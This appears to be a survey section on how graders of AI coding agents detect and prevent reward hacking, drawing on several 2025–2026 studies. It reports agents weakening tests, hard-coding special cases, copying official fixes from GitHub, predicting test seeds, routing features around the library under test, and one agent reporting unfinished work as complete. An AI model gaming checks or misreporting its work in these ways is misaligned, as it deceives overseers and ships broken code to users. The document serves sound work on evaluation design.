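The reference and comparator rarely need to change while an agent is working on the candidate, so the grader can keep fixed copies of both. An agent that thinks the comparator is too strict can submit a correct output that the comparator rejects. Whoever approves changes can then check whether a looser version still rejects outputs known to be wrong. If no reference exists, a separate author can write one from the specification without seeing the candidate, though that author and the agent may still misread the specification in the same way.

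### Restoring protected files

Many graders let agents edit any file, then restore the official tests before scoring. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent graded this way and a detector for its reward hacking. The detector separately records whether the agent attempted a hack and whether the attempt could plausibly have changed the score.

| Behavior | Does the detector count it as hacking? | Could it change the score? |
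|---|---|---|
| Weakening a test that the grader restores | Yes | No |
| Weakening a test that the grader leaves alone | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the official fix from a hidden source | Yes | Yes |
| Presenting a self-written test that can't fail as validation | No, it is reported separately | Almost never |

In one example, an agent wrote its own test that could not fail. The test checked that every threshold was at most 1 "or" at least 0, which is true of any number, when it should have used "and". The detector doesn't count such a test as hacking because it may be an honest mistake and the grader uses other tests. If the agent's own tests decided the score, the same mistake could let incorrect code pass.

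Simple rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts, and language model judges confirmed only 31 of those as hacking. Most of the flagged behavior was ordinary work, such as reading old commits or adding regression tests. The paper's figures for the overall rate of attempted hacks are slightly inconsistent, but none is much above 3%.

Kim and colleagues report that none of the attempts succeeded, but this contradicts an example in their appendix that they label as confirmed and effective. The agent downloaded the official fix for a Django bug from GitHub, submitted almost identical code and received the full reward. Restoring the tests could not have prevented this, because the agent had not changed them.

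Blocking the network would have prevented it. NIST now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, though it allows package installation and some approved websites in cybersecurity tasks, where agents have more legitimate uses for them. Running offline does not help if the answer is already on the machine. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes a task whose container held both the official solution and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests and confirmed that its files matched the solution byte for byte.

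### Grading in a clean environment

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) separates the agent from the grader more strictly. After the agent's container stops, the grader copies out the finished work and tests the copy in new containers that the agent never sees. A program outside the agent's sandbox also keeps a signed log of every command, so the agent can't rewrite the log.

Ghosh used tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters visible tests so that they contradict the specification. Any program that passes must therefore violate the specification. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. It could have edited the tests, but each time it passed, it had written a special case into its solution instead. Restoring the test files would not have stopped any of these cheats, but hidden tests with the correct answer exposed them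 all.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini compared three levels of access to the tests on tasks from SWE-bench:

- **Full access.** Agents could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other.
- **Read-only access.** Agents could no longer change the tests, which had been the main way that Claude models cheated. They could still write special cases or return objects that claim to equal everything.
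- **No access.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

A grader can combine the last two by letting agents read some tests and scoring them on held-out ones. However, held-out tests missed some shortcuts in the study by Gabor and colleagues.

### Frozen checks and fresh inputs

A separate author can write and finalize the tests before the coding agent starts. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5,545 training tasks. An agent removed a feature from an existing program and wrote tests based on how the original behaved. An agent then reviewed every assertion and replaced any that required something the task description did not. After that, the inputs and assertions were final.

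The system ran each task's tests in six fresh containers, and they had to fail twice without the feature and pass four times with the original code. Other agents looked for leftover copies of the deleted code and for wrong test verdicts on trial solutions, and the researchers dropped tasks with confirmed problems. The tests stayed outside the trained model's environment while it worked on a task. Training on 3,000 of the filtered tasks gave better results on all three benchmarks in the comparison than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones.

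A drawback of freezing the inputs is that they miss the same bugs in every attempt. Ye and colleagues made 32 attempts at each task during training. Suppose all 32 programs had the same bug, which one random input in a hundred triggers. A frozen set of 100 random inputs would have a 37% chance of missing the bug, and all 32 programs would then earn the full reward. With 100 fresh inputs for each program, about 12 would pass on average, and the chance that all 32 passed would be practically zero.

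For a property-based check, a grader can freeze the property and the generator but draw a new seed for each submission. This makes the reward noisier, since two copies of the same faulty program can get different scores. Recording the seed lets the developer reproduce any failure.

The grader should choose the seed only after the agent has submitted its code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined attempts that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. In one, the submitted code checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table the agent had written. The table would have been useless if the agent could not have predicted the seeds.

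### Why hiding the tests is not always enough

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. They used 222 tests to compare the library's behavior with the original's. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code.

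| | Without the tests | Able to run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 12 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148–189 | 221–222 in 11 runs, 161 in the other |
| Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one main feature | 0 | 7 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With them, the scores were almost perfect, except in one run where the agent never used the tests. But the tests ran on a demo application that the agent also wrote, and in seven runs the agent built features such as sorting or row selection directly into the demo. The library's own version of those features was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but reported that the work was complete.

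To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. In a Claude Opus 4.7 run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were genuine and the agents could not read them. Keeping the tests secret could not prevent it, because the agent controlled the connection between the tests and the product. An agent asked for a sorting library could do the same by leaving the faulty quicksort in the library and putting a correct sort in the demo, where it would pass every test on fresh random inputs.

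The remedy is for the grader to write the program that calls the library. The researchers did this for the six runs without test access, because those agents had not delivered a demo. They had to write a separate program for each library because each agent had chosen its own design. Specifying the interface in advance would avoid that work but leave the agent less freedom.

The prompt also made some difference. In six of the twelve runs with test access, it described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The demo bypassed the library in two of those six runs, compared with five of the six that used a looser prompt. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so the difference may not be due to that wording alone.

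### Relying on instructions

Other studies show that instructions can help a lot. Ghosh reran the same 60 impossible tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, adding a single sentence to the prompt. Cheats fell from 22 to eight when the sentence said that an AI would review the session, to six when it said a person would, and to one when it told the agent not to special-case the tests. Honest passes on the original tasks did not fall measurably.

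Stricter prompts reduce cheating by different amounts across models and tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On larger bug-fixing tasks, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Agents can also lose their instructions when they replace a long record of their work with a summary. Salle and colleagues counted how many of ProgramBench's three anti-cheating rules were missing from each summary. The average was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The number missing rose to about 2.7 by the thirtieth summary of a run, even though the summary prompt asked the agent to keep constraints.

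Real coding sessions showed a similar pattern. Summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone, a category that includes "Don't edit the tests."

Repeating the rules after each summary would take little effort, but it could prevent only some later violations, because the cheating on ProgramBench began before the first summary. File permissions would still work for an agent that has forgotten the rules or chosen to ignore them.

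### When agents need to change tests

Strict protection has a drawback, because changing tests is a normal part of programming. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 accepted pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 391 Java projects. About 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent had taken part, so an alarm that went off at every such change would be nearly useless.

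Pull requests involving agents were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete them than other pull requests of similar size in the same project. The odds of modifying a test were 24% to 30% lower. The study left out pull requests that developers rejected, so these figures don't show that agents rarely try to weaken tests.

Forbidding agents to write tests would also leave much of their code unchecked. Dipongkor, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. The agents' own tests increased coverage in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones.

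A reviewer therefore has to tell a necessary change from a weakened test. In an example Kim and colleagues give from SymPy, a mathematics library, the official fix made a function return a value instead of raising an error, so an agent was right to rewrite the test that expected the error. Their detector handles such cases by checking whether the official fix would satisfy the new assertion. In everyday development, there is no official fix to compare with, so the reviewer has to rely on the specification.

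Asking a language model to approve test changes by reading them is risky. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct patch. A second model then judged whether the tests worked. Of its 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. Where possible, an approver should run a proposed test on both a correct program and a wrong one.

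Agents also need an honest way to object to a test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let agents stop and ask for human help if they found an error in a task. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option also slightly reduced performance on the original tasks.

### What independent testing costs

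Sion and April propose that one agent build the program, another test it, and a person decide whether to release it. The tester first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code. After those tests are frozen, the tester reads the code and adds more. The builder sees the inputs that fail and the rule each one breaks, but not the tests themselves.

In their experiment, the independent tests caught 95.4% of the planted faults, compared with 85.1% for the builder's own tests. A tester from another company did no better than the builder, also catching 85.1%, though it may have been a weaker model. The best-performing version used about 126,000 extra tokens (the units of text that models process) for each small program.

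The process also blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the false alarms came from a bug in the researchers' test runner, which called some tests without the arguments they needed. With that bug fixed, the independent tests would still have blocked eight correct programs. Every finished program in the study was correct, so the experiment couldn't measure how many faulty ones the process would stop.

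Established benchmarks contain the same kind of mistake. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the tests for at least 59.4% rejected correct solutions. Bad tests also encourage cheating, so giving the grader sole control of the tests is not always safer.

Repairs also take a lot of time. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. After these repairs, Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

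Sion and April suggest matching the testing effort to the risk. They would require tests that detect every mutant of the access checks in code that controls who can read private documents, but would accept a few example tests for a tool that formats text.
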